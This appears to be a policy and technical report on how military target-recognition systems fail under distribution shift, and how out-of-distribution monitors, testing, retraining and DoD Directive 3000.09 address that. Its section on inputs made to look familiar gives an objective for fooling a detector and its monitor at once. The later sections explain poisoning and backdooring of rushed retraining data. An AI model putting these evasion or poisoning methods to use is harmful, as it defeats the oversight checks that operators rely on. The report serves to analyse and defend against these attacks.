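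Research papers usually report the score used earlier for AutoDetect, on which 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that this score can mislead when one kind of input is much more common than the other, because it doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are.

The 95% is also hard to know in advance, because measuring it requires examples of unfamiliar inputs. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) reports that the right threshold for radar images varies considerably with the number and type of unknown classes. Developers usually set the threshold through experiments with a few test samples. A threshold that works well for unfamiliar lorries may therefore miss most unfamiliar launchers.

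### What operators do with alerts

If the drone records one frame a second, 10,000 frames take less than three hours. An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each of the 590 alerts needs nearly five hours. The analyst will have to skip some to keep up, and will soon notice that most are false. Dismissing every alert unread would be right 84% of the time, but the analyst would then miss all the unfamiliar frames that the monitor correctly flagged.

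The system can also act on an alert itself, by withholding its answer or, as SEI suggests for autonomous vehicles, by falling back on more cautious behaviour. Withholding a proposed target while someone checks it usually does little harm in a planned campaign, but for a system that defends a ship against a missile, the delay may be worse than a wrong answer.

An alert also doesn't show the operator what is wrong. DataEval's *Out of distribution data* distinguishes corrupted inputs, such as images with sensor noise, from valid images of a class that was missing from training. A crew should clean the lens in the first case and look closely at the object in the second, so a monitor is more useful if it displays the image beside the most similar training examples.

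The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which SEI and the Pentagon's research and engineering office launched in 2023, studies how far operators should rely on a system. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its reliability justifies. Frequent false alerts can make operators trust a system too little, while a lack of alerts can make them trust it too much. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, there were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust.

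CaTE has since produced a guidebook on developing and testing autonomous weapons that use machine learning, covering the systems' reliability and operators' trust in them. Researchers at the US Army's Armaments Center also contributed to the effort, as Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*. SEI says it regularly encounters problems like the one in the snowy mountains when it helps the Pentagon prepare systems for use, but gives no figures for how well any monitor handled them.

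### Conformal prediction

A system can also express doubt by giving more than one answer. Conformal prediction returns a set, such as "tank or truck", that contains the correct answer at a chosen rate, say 90%. Developers start with $n$ labelled images that they didn't use for training. For each image $x_i$ with correct answer $y_i$, they calculate

$$s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i),$$

which is large when the network gave the correct answer a low probability. If $\alpha$ is the share of misses they will accept, they sort these values and let $q$ be the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. The set for a new image $x$ is then

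$$C(x) = \{\,k : 1 - p_k(x) \le q\,\}.$$

With 99 images and $\alpha = 10\%$, $q$ is the 90th smallest value. If $q$ is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 30%. For an image with probabilities of 55% for tank, 35% for truck and 10% for car, the set is "tank or truck".

The proof assumes that the new image comes from the same distribution as the 99. Its value of $s$ is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the values are sorted. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct answer. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, but the sets are larger.

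The guarantee is an average over all inputs. Suppose 90% of the test images show desert, where the sets contain the correct answer 95% of the time, and 10% show forest, where they do so 45% of the time. The overall hit rate is

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 45\% = 90\%.$$

If the unit moves into the forest, the hit rate falls to 45%, but the software will still label its answers as 90% sets. The hit rate falls because the new images don't come from the same mix as the 99, so the $s$ of a new image is no longer equally likely to fall at any place in the order.

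Under pure covariate shift, developers can restore the guarantee by reweighting the test images to match the new conditions, but this has the same limits as reweighting test results. Reweighting doesn't help under concept shift, such as when civilian trucks start carrying rockets.

A larger set can serve as a warning that the network can't narrow down the answer. But the set depends on the network's probabilities, so an overconfident network may return a single wrong answer for an unfamiliar launcher.

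### Watching a stream for gradual drift

Some changes are too slight to notice in one frame but are obvious across many. If the monitor normally flags 5% of familiar frames, a batch of 1,000 should produce about 50 alerts, give or take 7. If dust on the lens raises the rate to 8%, the batch produces about 80 alerts, which chance would hardly ever cause. The total would not reveal a single unfamiliar launcher, however. The monitor may flag its frame clearly, but one extra alert is well within the normal variation between batches.

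A rise from 5% to 6% would be hard to see in one batch because it adds only ten alerts. Over 20 batches it adds 200 to an expected 1,000, where chance accounts for about 31. A running total can pick up such slow changes:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + a_t - a_0 - c).$$

Here $a_t$ is the share of frames flagged in batch $t$, $a_0$ is the normal share, and $c$ is a small allowance for chance. If $a_0$ is 5%, $c$ is 0.5% and the true share is 6%, the total grows by about half a percentage point per batch until it reaches the alarm level. Consecutive frames resemble one another, so alert counts vary more than they would if frames were independent, and engineers should set the alarm level from recorded flights.

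The reference data must also stay fixed. A monitor that compares each day's frames only with the previous day's will detect almost no change on any day of autumn, even though the landscape turns from green to brown over the season.

DataEval's *Monitor shifts in operational data* shows testers how to compare successive chunks of field data with a reference set, using tests like those for whole datasets. DataEval's *Detect drift with prediction uncertainty* tracks an object detector's uncertainty by predicted class. This could reveal that the detector has become less certain about its "truck" predictions but not its "tank" predictions. SEI's Portend toolset simulates drift so that developers can find out which measurements would detect it.

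### Tests on radar and overhead images

In an Air Force Research Laboratory study, *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023), researchers trained a classifier on seven of the ten MSTAR vehicle types, with 25 radar images of each, and used the other three types as unfamiliar inputs. The classifier's highest class probability was then used to tell known from unknown vehicles, and this method scored 0.82. With one training image per type, it scored 0.54, close to guessing.

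The same classifier scored 0.22 on handwritten digits, so it usually gave a digit a higher top probability than a vehicle it had learned. The researchers fixed this with outlier exposure, which means training the classifier to give all classes equal probability on unrelated images, in this case mostly radar images of ships. The score for digits rose to 0.96, but the score for unknown vehicles, which an army would care about more, rose only to 0.84.

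The study also found a conflict between detecting new vehicle types and accepting known vehicles under new conditions. When the radar looked down at 30 degrees instead of the 17 degrees used in training, known vehicles got scores about as low as unknown ones. A threshold strict enough to catch most new vehicle types would therefore also flag most known vehicles seen from the new angle.

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether unfamiliar images are the ones a model gets wrong. The team, from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and the company Dynetics, trained radar classifiers on simulated images with heavy added noise. They measured the distance from each image's embedding to its nearest reference example, and flagged the image if that distance was greater than for 99% of the reference images. The table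 gives the range of results for the four classifiers they examined closely.

| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Measured, from about 30 degrees | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The clean simulated images looked much less familiar than the measured ones, yet the classifiers classified them better, because removing the noise had made them both unusual and easy. On the images from 30 degrees, the classifier that flagged the most images as unfamiliar was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this method of detecting unfamiliar inputs is not a good substitute for measuring performance.

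In their data, all four classifiers did worse on the flagged images than on the rest, by 11 to 24 percentage points, among measured images taken from similar angles. An alert can therefore help an analyst choose which images to check within one set, even though the share of images flagged is a poor guide to which set is harder.

Tests with drones are less encouraging. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler* (Kulhandjian and Aslanyan, 2026) simulated a radar that uses reflected 5G signals to recognise drones by their rotors. The researchers held back one to three of six target types and trained classifiers on the rest. The best classifier identified 97% of known targets correctly, but scores for detecting unknown ones ranged from 0.25 to 0.63 across methods and set-ups. In the lowest-scoring case, the monitor usually rated an unseen racing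 drone as more familiar than the known targets.

Kulhandjian and Aslanyan put more weight on another result. When they generated extra training examples that obeyed the physics of rotors, software could group two unknown drone types almost perfectly. But in operation the system would group only the inputs its monitor had already flagged, so good grouping helps little if the monitor misses the drones.

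Results on satellite images look better. *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data* (Warner and Patel, 2024) reports that newer methods reliably identified unfamiliar images in a task that separated ships from clutter, which may be easier than telling one armoured vehicle from another. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) presents TARDIS, which sorts unlabelled field images into probably familiar and probably unfamiliar by comparing their internal features with those of training images. In 13 of 17 set-ups with civilian satellite data, the sorting came close to the theoretical upper limit. The method needs a supply of field images first, so it suits a long campaign better than an opening strike.

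*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the radar field, still lists alerts for unfamiliar inputs as a direction for future work.

### Do the scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that the weak results have a common cause. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, but its training doesn't require it to learn what separates those classes from everything else. A classifier trained on cars and trucks may label a dog as a truck with high confidence if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars. High uncertainty means that the classifier doesn't clearly favour one of its classes, and a large distance means that the embedding is unusual, but neither is the same as the input coming from a different distribution.

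In one test, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then given images of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.54, because training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats. Familiar images can also cause problems, because pictures that contain several objects, such as a tank beside a truck, produce high uncertainty even when the training data include many like them.

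They also tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, methods based on the class scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. At that rate, the monitor in the worked example would catch fewer than 40 of the 100 unfamiliar frames, and at most 7% of its alerts would be right.

The usual remedies help only partly. Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. An extra "other" class worked only for objects similar to its training examples. Disagreement among models shrinks as training data grow, so a large set of familiar images can make the models agree about unfamiliar ones too. Larger networks did better, but even the largest tested had an error of over 5% that no method based on its features could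 remove. In *Preliminary Results for Using Uncertainty and Out-of-distribution Detection to Identify Unreliable Predictions*, written for Sandia National Laboratories, Doak and Darling point out that most methods for estimating uncertainty also learn from data, so they can have the same gaps as the model they check.

The criticism is right about what the scores measure, but uncertainty about the label still helps a commander judge whether the answer is likely to be wrong. The commander may not care which distribution an image came from. The ambiguous picture of a tank beside a truck deserves a second look even if it is familiar.

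### Why no monitor catches every novelty

Better scores can't remove every limit. Let $P$ be the distribution of familiar inputs and $Q$ that of some new kind of input. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of inputs. The inputs that a monitor flags are one such set, so

$$\text{detection rate} \;\le\; \text{false-alarm rate} + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

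If a new launcher looks so much like a common truck that the total variation distance between their inputs is 0.2, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate can detect at most 25% of the launchers, whatever score it uses. The distance between civilian trucks that carry hidden rockets and harmless ones is zero, so the monitor flags both at the same rate.

A similar argument rules out a monitor that detects every kind of novelty. Any monitor that doesn't flag everything leaves some possible inputs unflagged, and a new situation that produces only those inputs will never trigger an alert. Lowering the threshold shrinks the set of unflagged inputs, but only flagging everything eliminates it. Many real novelties are easier to detect than this worst case, and Rainey's team flagged every one of 7,200 photographs of household objects. Still, a monitor can be good at detecting only certain kinds of novelty,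 and its designers have to choose which.

SEI therefore calls out-of-distribution detection a "last line of defense". It also wants developers to test rigorously, build separate monitors for known failures, and identify the conditions in which a model's reliability is unknown.

### Inputs made to look familiar

An enemy can aim for the region that the monitor leaves unflagged. SEI warns that adversaries may create inputs that fool both the main system and its monitor. An attacker who knows both can extend the gradient method described earlier. If $u$ is the monitor's unfamiliarity score and $c$ sets how much weight it gets, the attacker looks for the small change $\delta$ that maximises

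$$L(f(x+\delta),y) - c\,u(x+\delta).$$

The attacker may not need the extra term against the top class probability or the energy score. A change that makes the detector classify a tank as a truck with high confidence raises the truck score, which also makes the image look familiar. Distance and disagreement measures are harder to defeat, because the attacker has to imitate the embedding of a real truck or fool several models at once.

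Ordinary deception evades a monitor more easily. A convincing inflatable tank looks like the tanks in the training data, and a launcher inside a standard lorry body looks like a lorry. If the detector's developers had included a monitor, the tyres on Russian bombers might have drawn attention to the aircraft.

An enemy can also exploit a monitor's sensitivity to give analysts more alerts to check. Suppose enemy troops scatter brightly painted panels that appear in 1,000 of the 9,900 familiar frames, and the monitor flags 95% of those 1,000. The analysts then have 1,490 alerts to check instead of 590, and only 6% of them are the original 95 alerts for something unfamiliar.

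## Limits on use, testing and retraining in the field

Commanders often can't prove that a system's training data match the coming operation, and no monitor will catch every mismatch. They can still limit where and when they use the system, have people check its answers against another source, prepare to work without it, or retrain it on images from the operation.

### Confining a system to tested conditions

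CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their staff may use a decision-support system. For the vehicle detector, a commander might permit use only over desert, in daylight, from April to October and with one type of sensor. Software can enforce most of these limits because each image arrives with coordinates, a time and a sensor number.

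The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon to complete its attack within the period and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get input from its operator.

Limits on where and when a model may be used don't cover enemy tactics such as hiding rockets in civilian trucks. An order can exclude forests, but nobody knows which trucks to exclude.

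Narrow tools are easier to restrict to tested uses than general-purpose ones. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that works out which areas a sniper can see from a given point. It contrasts this with language-model products that companies advertise as all-purpose assistants, which identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose plans and send commands to drones. Operators are likely to use such an assistant for tasks that nobody has tested it on. Probasco and colleagues want developers to limit each language model to a defined set of tested tasks, though they don't oppose the models themselves.

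That limit is hard to enforce. An officer who asks which unit holds a town may next ask which unit will hold it in a week. Answering the second question requires predicting human decisions, and Probasco and colleagues think such predictions deserve extra scrutiny.

Restrictions can also do harm. Suppose the detector finds 60% of tanks in forest, while analysts working without it would find 40%. Banning it in forests would then make the unit miss more tanks. The commander should compare the detector with the available alternative, which requires some labelled forest images.

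### Confirmation from an independent source

Human confirmation helps most when the person has information the system didn't use. In the original test, the vehicle detector raised 90 correct alerts and 99 false ones. Suppose an analyst who looks at the same image tiles accepts 95% of the correct alerts but also 60% of the false ones, because many of those objects really do look like tanks. Now suppose a ground patrol checks the alerts instead, confirming 80% of the real tanks and wrongly confirming 5% of the false alerts.

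| Check | Correct alerts accepted | False alerts accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Analyst looks at the same tile | 86 | 59 | 59% |
| Ground patrol | 72 | 5 | 94% |

The patrol removes nearly all the false alerts but also misses 18 real tanks, so it is more useful for deciding whether to fire than for deciding whether to keep watching.

Two reports that draw on the same database entry are not independent. Checking the old record again would have repeated the mistake at Minab, whereas a recent image could have exposed it. Likewise, the formal report on the Chinese ship added no evidence for the chatbot's claim.

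Confirmation also goes out of date. In a hypothetical from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the original approval still covers a search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

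Confirming targets carefully takes many people. If each of 1,000 targets takes 15 minutes to check, the total is 250 hours, and finishing in a day requires about ten analysts on duty around the clock. This puts pressure on commanders to shorten the check or drop it.

According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, a revision of US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The reply concerns current practice, so it is compatible with the doctrine's description of a possible future.

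### Working without the system

A fallback is whatever the unit does when it switches the system off. It might return to an earlier version, use a simpler tool or have analysts search the images themselves. Each option needs preparation. Analysts who haven't searched images by hand for a year will be slow, and a headquarters that cut staff because software did the work may not have enough analysts.

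Some systems have no good fallback. A drone that has lost its radio link can't get guidance from its operator, so its only safe choice may be to abandon the attack. Missile defence is harder still, because breaking off lets the missile through. *Artificial Intelligence And War* (Kuntz, 2025) cites a reported 15 seconds from launch to impact for Israel's Iron Dome, which fires interceptors autonomously. Developers of such a system have to do most of their checking before the attack.

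### One retraining cycle

Suppose enemy crews cover their tanks with a new kind of net, and the share of vehicles the detector finds falls from 90% to 30%. Before the detector can be retrained, aircraft collect images of the nets, with patrols or radio intercepts helping to locate the tanks. Two analysts then label each image tile independently. At ten seconds a tile, 6,000 tiles take each analyst nearly 17 hours, although more pairs of analysts could share the work.

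Engineers fine-tune the detector on some of the new tiles mixed with old training data, because a network trained only on covered tanks can become worse at finding uncovered ones. Testers run the updated detector on new tiles that the engineers didn't use, and on the original test set to check for lost abilities. The unit then installs the new version on a few aircraft before the rest, and keeps the old version ready.

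Training can be the quickest step in updating a model. Maven's suppliers retrained their algorithms for Ukraine overnight, and the X-62A's developers could update its agents within hours. Collecting field data may be the bottleneck, since few of the companies Vasankari met in Ukraine said they did it.

Testing must speed up too. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, said the Air Force used to upgrade some of its software every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing. AI updates may come every few hours or days. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Shanahan suggested that specially qualified people could test them within combat units instead of sending every update back to a central facility.

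Having each unit retrain its own detector would save time, but a single unit has few labelled images. If 20 units retrain separately, the force will have 20 detectors with different faults, and a test of one will provide little information about the others. But an enemy who corrupts one unit's data will not automatically corrupt the other units' data.

### How haste lets poisoned data in

The National Academies warn that an enemy can manipulate training data when developers update a deployed model for new conditions. The enemy may know roughly when the update will happen, because its own change of tactics may have prompted it.

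An enemy can stage what appears in new images from the front. Suppose a unit collects 400 images of tanks under nets, and the enemy has placed painted panels in 20 of the scenes, or 5% of the batch. Mixing the batch with 9,600 older images lowers the share to 0.2% but also makes the nets rare. Engineers may therefore include each new image ten times so that the detector learns to recognize tanks under nets, which raises the poisoned share to about 1.5%. That may still be too little to create a backdoor in an object detector, but the enemy has influenced the training data without breaking into a computer.

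Shortcuts in labelling can expose retraining to data poisoning. To save time, developers may let the current detector label new images and have people check only the uncertain ones. If an enemy uses a pattern that makes the detector confidently label a tank as a truck, the false label can then enter the next version's training data without human review. A second analyst might catch the error, but a unit that wants an update by morning is likely to skip that check.

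Tests can miss the poisoning as well. If the held-back images come from the same flights as the training images, they contain the same panels. Testers should therefore use images from a different day and, if possible, a different source. The National Academies consider it impractical to test for every possible backdoor trigger, and put more weight on denying attackers access to the data and on monitoring performance during use. They want testers to simulate an attack to check whether the monitoring detects it.

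Some safeguards fit even into a short retraining cycle. Checking hashes takes minutes, and a fast backdoor scanner such as ODSCAN can finish well within a night. Testers can also run the old and new versions of the model on the same 10,000 tiles and look only at those where the answers differ. If 150 tiles differ, one analyst can check them in 50 minutes at 20 seconds each. This comparison would expose many accidental faults, but not a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the tiles.

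### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 covers both autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Tests must give enough confidence that either kind will work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A test against stationary, uncamouflaged tanks would not meet that standard. The directive's definition of failure includes those caused by decoys, spoofing, supply-chain tampering and unexpected battlefield situations.

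The Department of Defense wants both fast retraining and repeated testing. Testers must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. They must also check that later changes haven't damaged critical safety features, using automated tools wherever feasible. The armed service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing.

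Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include some systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attack under human supervision. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. These are largely the changes that cause distribution shift. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so many small updates could together produce a very different weapon without any one of them requiring a review.

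The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the directive's separate section on testing.

The bigger gap is decision support, because the directive covers only weapon systems. Software such as Maven can therefore contribute to a strike without undergoing the directive's tests, unless it counts as part of a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that commands a munition and can select and engage targets by itself. That would cover some AI agents, but probably not tools that only make recommendations.

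The 2023 requirements described here may change soon. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about any revision that would compress testing or limit human judgement over the use of force. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security.

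### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires any state party that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For a machine-learning system, the answer depends partly on test data. Lawyers can't judge whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians in a city if testers have measured its performance only in a desert.

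The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when a service plans to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Neither the protocol nor the directive specifies how much retraining makes a weapon new or modified. A sensible approach would be for lawyers to approve a range of conditions and a minimum performance in advance, so that an update needs another review only if it falls outside that range or below that minimum.

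Hegseth has shortened the legal review of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that his memorandum of 28 September 2026 asks lawyers to finish within ten days of receiving the required information. Ten days may be enough if the tests are already complete, but if they are not, the deadline will not provide the missing results.

### The 2026 strategy and the smaller test office

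In the AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, says that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". It wants AI suppliers to deliver their latest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases.

The strategy also lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that don't come from statute. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, so the board could in principle waive parts of it, although the strategy doesn't mention the directive.

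A 30-day deadline leaves little time to test decision-support systems carefully. If a new language model replaces the old one, the old test results no longer show how well the system works. Staff would have to repeat the tests for every task they use it for, including tests of how people respond to the system's mistakes. They could do this within 30 days for a short list of tasks with prepared tests, but would be unlikely to manage it for an all-purpose assistant.

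The Pentagon had already reduced its capacity for independent testing. In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, roughly half its previous size. He said that the office had redundant functions and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Under Directive 3000.09, this office sets standards for realistic testing and for collecting data after fielding, and evaluates whether weapons under its oversight meet the testing standards. Frequent retraining adds to this work, and the office now has fewer people to do it.

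UA.News' *GAO* relays findings from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. By April 2026 the Pentagon had yet to complete 29 of the 64 actions in its plan for responsible AI. The unit in charge was also short of staff, with only three of its ten posts filled by February.

The White House's June memorandum also calls for faster adoption but is more favourable to testing. It requires testing of AI systems across the national security agencies, asks for standard test methods within 120 days, and plans an AI test range if Congress provides the money. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Showing that a system meets this definition would require testing it under distribution shift.

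Congress may also change who does the testing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate proposal for a robotics command with its own budget and authority over operational tests. Such a command could test quickly and with experienced operators, but it would be judging systems it wants to field.

### Speed or testing first

The argument for speed is that a unit under drone attack may lose soldiers while officials examine a defence that would have worked. The September memorandum therefore tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and allows interim approval when tests suggest the danger is low or manageable. In MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth says the lesson of Ukraine is the need for a system that maximises the ability to adapt.

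Advocates of speed also argue that some failures appear only when a system is used in the field. The Department of War strategy calls for continuous field experiments, with feedback within days and updates faster than the enemy can adapt. The argument for field use is strong where the enemy's behaviour causes the shift, because testers can't fully reproduce that behaviour in peacetime. Shanahan agrees that an AI system will become outdated without frequent updates in a conflict, but warns that rushing systems into the field to compete with China will expose faults on the battlefield.

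Probasco and colleagues argue that testers can't establish whether a system works until someone has defined what it is for. They want tests under different operational conditions, so that users know where it performs well and badly. The National Academies want testing, including attacks by red teams, to cover development, deployment and retraining. Kuntz accepts that the United States urgently needs military AI, but argues that the country can't responsibly rely on AI in sensitive roles until it can predict the effects. According to Kuntz, individual programmes sometimes measure accuracy well, but the Pentagon seems to have no department-wide measures to inform commanders' decisions.

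A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the enemy adopts a new disguise every 30 days. The existing detector finds 30% of the newly disguised tanks, and a good update finds 80%. Developers need five days to make an update, but one in ten is faulty and finds only 10%. Testing catches every faulty update, and the developers' second attempt always works.

| Time spent on testing | Average detection rate |
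|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| Two days | 67% |
| Ten days | 53% |

Testing for two days gives a slightly better result than skipping the test, while testing for ten days gives a much worse one. The first row assumes that nobody notices a faulty update until the next disguise appears. If crews notice within two days and go back to the old version, skipping the test also gives about 67%. The case for fielding an update before testing it therefore depends on how quickly people notice that the system is wrong.

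In some tasks, operators find out quickly when a model fails. Crews defending a trench against drones can see when one gets through, and a false alarm in open country may waste only ammunition. The enemy also changes its drones often, so fielding an update quickly matters more than testing it at length. The same weapon near an airport needs stricter limits, because a false alarm there could bring down a passenger aircraft. Josh Wallin of CNAS similarly argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon should test an AI system for personnel administration very differently from a weapon, and that it will move too slowly if it treats them alike.

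Fast retraining is less useful for systems that propose targets from intelligence records. Months may pass before anyone establishes what a missile hit, and an update can't undo the strike. Developers get even less feedback from systems that warn of invasions, because invasions are so rare. For both uses, commanders should set and test the limits on a system's use before relying on it. CSET also recommends regular recertification of the units that use decision-support systems, qualifying examinations for operators involved in lethal operations, and a record of incidents. These measures would let a force change its software during a war without relying on an old approval.

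The argument that use reveals failures doesn't hold for backdoors, because a poisoned detector may work normally for months until the enemy displays the trigger. Even ordinary failures are found only if someone is looking for them. In October 2026 the GAO reported on its survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, which included automatic target identification. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.
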